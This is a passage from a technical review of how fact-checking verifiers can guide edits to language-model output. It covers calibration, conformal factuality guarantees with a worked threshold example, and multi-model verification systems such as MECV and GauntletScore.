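Seo and colleagues also found that prompted models do better with examples. With nine worked examples in the prompt, o1 reached a macro F1 of 88.7 on the cleaned data, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Adding 25,200 synthetic claims of this kind to the ANLI training data for an 8-billion-parameter model raised its F1 from 58.5 to 66.0 on one set of complex claims and from 75.6 to 81.0 on another. Such training should help with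 edits to claims that combine several facts, but Seo and colleagues, like Hobbs and Hinson, tested only the verifiers' verdicts, not edits guided by them.

### Calibrated scores

A verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the evidence supports the sentences it scores. For example, the evidence should support about 80% of the sentences it scores at about 0.8. Many verifiers are poorly calibrated. *MiniCheck* notes that most fact-checking models return scores near the ends of the range, so small changes to the threshold have little effect.

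Calibrating a verifier usually keeps its scores in the same order, so it wouldn't change which rewrite a system chooses by support alone. It could change the choice in VENCE, which also penalises a rewrite for each changed word. Suppose an overconfident verifier gives a false claim 0.001 and its correction 0.999. The verifier term then favours the correction by 6.9, enough to outweigh six changed words. If calibration changes the scores to 0.10 and 0.80, the advantage falls to 2.1, enough to outweigh only two. Calibration could therefore prevent needlessly large rewrites, but it could also block a correction that needs three new words. Whether VENCE would correct more claims with calibrated scores is untested.

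A verifier calibrated on ordinary claims may also score an editor's output too high, because an editor that keeps the highest-scoring of many rewrites tends to select those the verifier overrates.

### Conformal factuality

Another approach is to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen error rate, whether or not the scores are calibrated. Mohri and Hashimoto do this for answers with several claims in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their system makes an answer less specific until it is likely to be correct. To do this in their experiments, it removes the least certain claims.

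The threshold comes from a set of $n$ calibration answers whose claims people have labelled. For each answer, the system finds the lowest safe threshold, which is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none. Removing every claim at or below that score leaves only true ones. For a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the system sorts these safe thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the one in position

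$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine calibration answers, with safe thresholds of 0, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.40, 0.52, 0.63, 0.74 and 0.93, and the permitted error rate is 20%. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.74. The system then applies it to a new answer:

| Claim in the new answer | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One True Thing is an American film | 0.95 | keep |
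| Carl Franklin directed it | 0.88 | keep |
| It came out in 1998 | 0.70 | remove |
| It won three major awards | 0.35 | remove |

The guarantee assumes that the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine. Its safe threshold is then equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten thresholds are sorted, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. If it is, every claim the system keeps is true. Statisticians call the same-source assumption exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the answers arrived carries no information.

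The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the system then has to remove more. In the example, it removed the correct release date. The guarantee also doesn't overcome the precision ceiling, because an empty answer counts as correct. It holds only on average over answers, so the error rate can be higher for some subjects than for others. Guaranteeing an error rate of 5% takes at least 19 calibration answers, so nine are not enough.

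Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4's answers, using scores from GPT-4 itself. On biographies from the FActScore dataset, the share of answers without a false claim rose from 30% to 80%. It rose from 78% to 93% on short factual questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, and the answers kept most of their claims. Unlike the earlier remedies, this one improved the text and not only the verdicts, but it removed errors without supplying the right facts. A method of this kind would at best reduce the German film claim to "One True Thing is a film".

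Studies from 2026 tested what happens when new data don't resemble the calibration data:

- *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) covers a method that keeps the reliable opening steps of a solution. With a threshold from arithmetic problems and a target error rate of 5%, the actual rate on GSM8K's school mathematics problems was 14.8%. In the opposite direction, it stayed close to the target.
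- *ConformalGuard* (2026) covers a filter that was supposed to flag no more than 1% of legitimate emails. With a threshold from one collection of emails, it flagged 2.1% of those in another when BERT supplied the scores, but only 0.6% when Claude did.
- *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) applies conformal factuality itself to answers from the small model Qwen3-4B. The guarantee proved unreliable when the calibration claims came from Mohri and Hashimoto's data instead of the new model's answers.

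The error rate can thus double or triple without a developer being able to tell from the scores. Editing makes such a mismatch likely, because a rewrite is a different kind of sentence from the claim it replaces. The developer would need labelled rewrites from the same editor, and new ones whenever the editor, the verifier or the subject changed.

### Verifiers from different model families

Repeating a check with another verifier doesn't help when both make the same mistakes. For this reason, some systems combine models from different companies, though the cardiology audit did not.

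Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, tested this idea on actual corrections. Their system, MECV, uses Alibaba's Qwen-Plus to split a summary into claims. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then compare each claim with the article, Wikipedia and web search results, and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly these sources contradict it. If the average rating is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus rewrites the claim. The process can repeat up to three times.

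The test used 100 news summaries, of which 43 were faithful and 57 contained a small deliberate error. The table gives results for the 57 false summaries, with the faithful ones for comparison. A separate NLI model estimated how well each summary agreed with a correct one, and Qwen-Plus rated factuality.

| | Entailment (%) | Contradiction (%) | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| False summaries, uncorrected | 21 | 72 | 67 |
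| False summaries after MECV | 25 | 69 | 69 |
| Faithful summaries | 84 | 2 | 99 |

MECV left all the faithful summaries unchanged, a much better result than that of the systems in the audits, but it also left most of the false ones unchanged. The entailment score rose by 4 points, compared with a gap of 63 points between false and faithful summaries. Over all 100 summaries, the factuality score rose from 81 to 82.

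Human raters found a larger improvement. Their average rating for factual reliability on 50 summaries rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. This is hard to reconcile with how rarely MECV edits. A rise of 0.36 is 18 points across the 50 summaries, and a single summary can gain at most 4. At least five summaries would have had to improve, nearly all of them from the worst rating to the best, or more would have had to improve by less.

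The experiments don't show whether using different model families helped. Xie and Ni mention comparisons in which one model does everything, but they report only a change of rewriter. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen-Plus and the two verifiers stayed the same, MECV made no edits. The scores were similar because MECV had barely changed the summaries with Qwen-Plus either, though Xie and Ni interpret the similarity as a sign of robustness. The result shows that good verifiers aren't enough, because the model that extracts and rewrites the claims can prevent any correction.

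GauntletScore is a better test of combining verifiers, though only for verdicts. On the full benchmark, it scored 1.7 and 2.2 points higher than its two decision models, but on the sample it scored only 0.4 points higher than its general model, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining three models may therefore be no better than using the best one.

The rule for combining models also matters. GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two models agree on it. Compared with the general model alone, its rate of wrongly rejecting supported claims was 2.7 points lower, but its rate of missing unsupported claims was 2.0 points higher. This trade-off suits deciding whether to edit an existing sentence, because a false rejection could prompt an edit to correct text. Accepting a rewrite calls for the opposite rule, where two models must agree that the evidence supports it.

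Hobbs and Hinson's results suggest how much this second rule could help. Their two decision models both confidently accepted 5,911 of the 29,320 test claims, and 98.7% of those were supported. This means they both accepted about 26% of all supported claims and 1.1% of unsupported ones. If 30% of an editor's rewrites were right, the precision ceiling would be about 91%, compared with about 60% for decision model A alone on the same claims. The editor would need about 12 tries for each accepted rewrite. Hobbs and Hinson don't report how often each model was right when it alone was confident, so some of the improvement may come from requiring high confidence rather than agreement.
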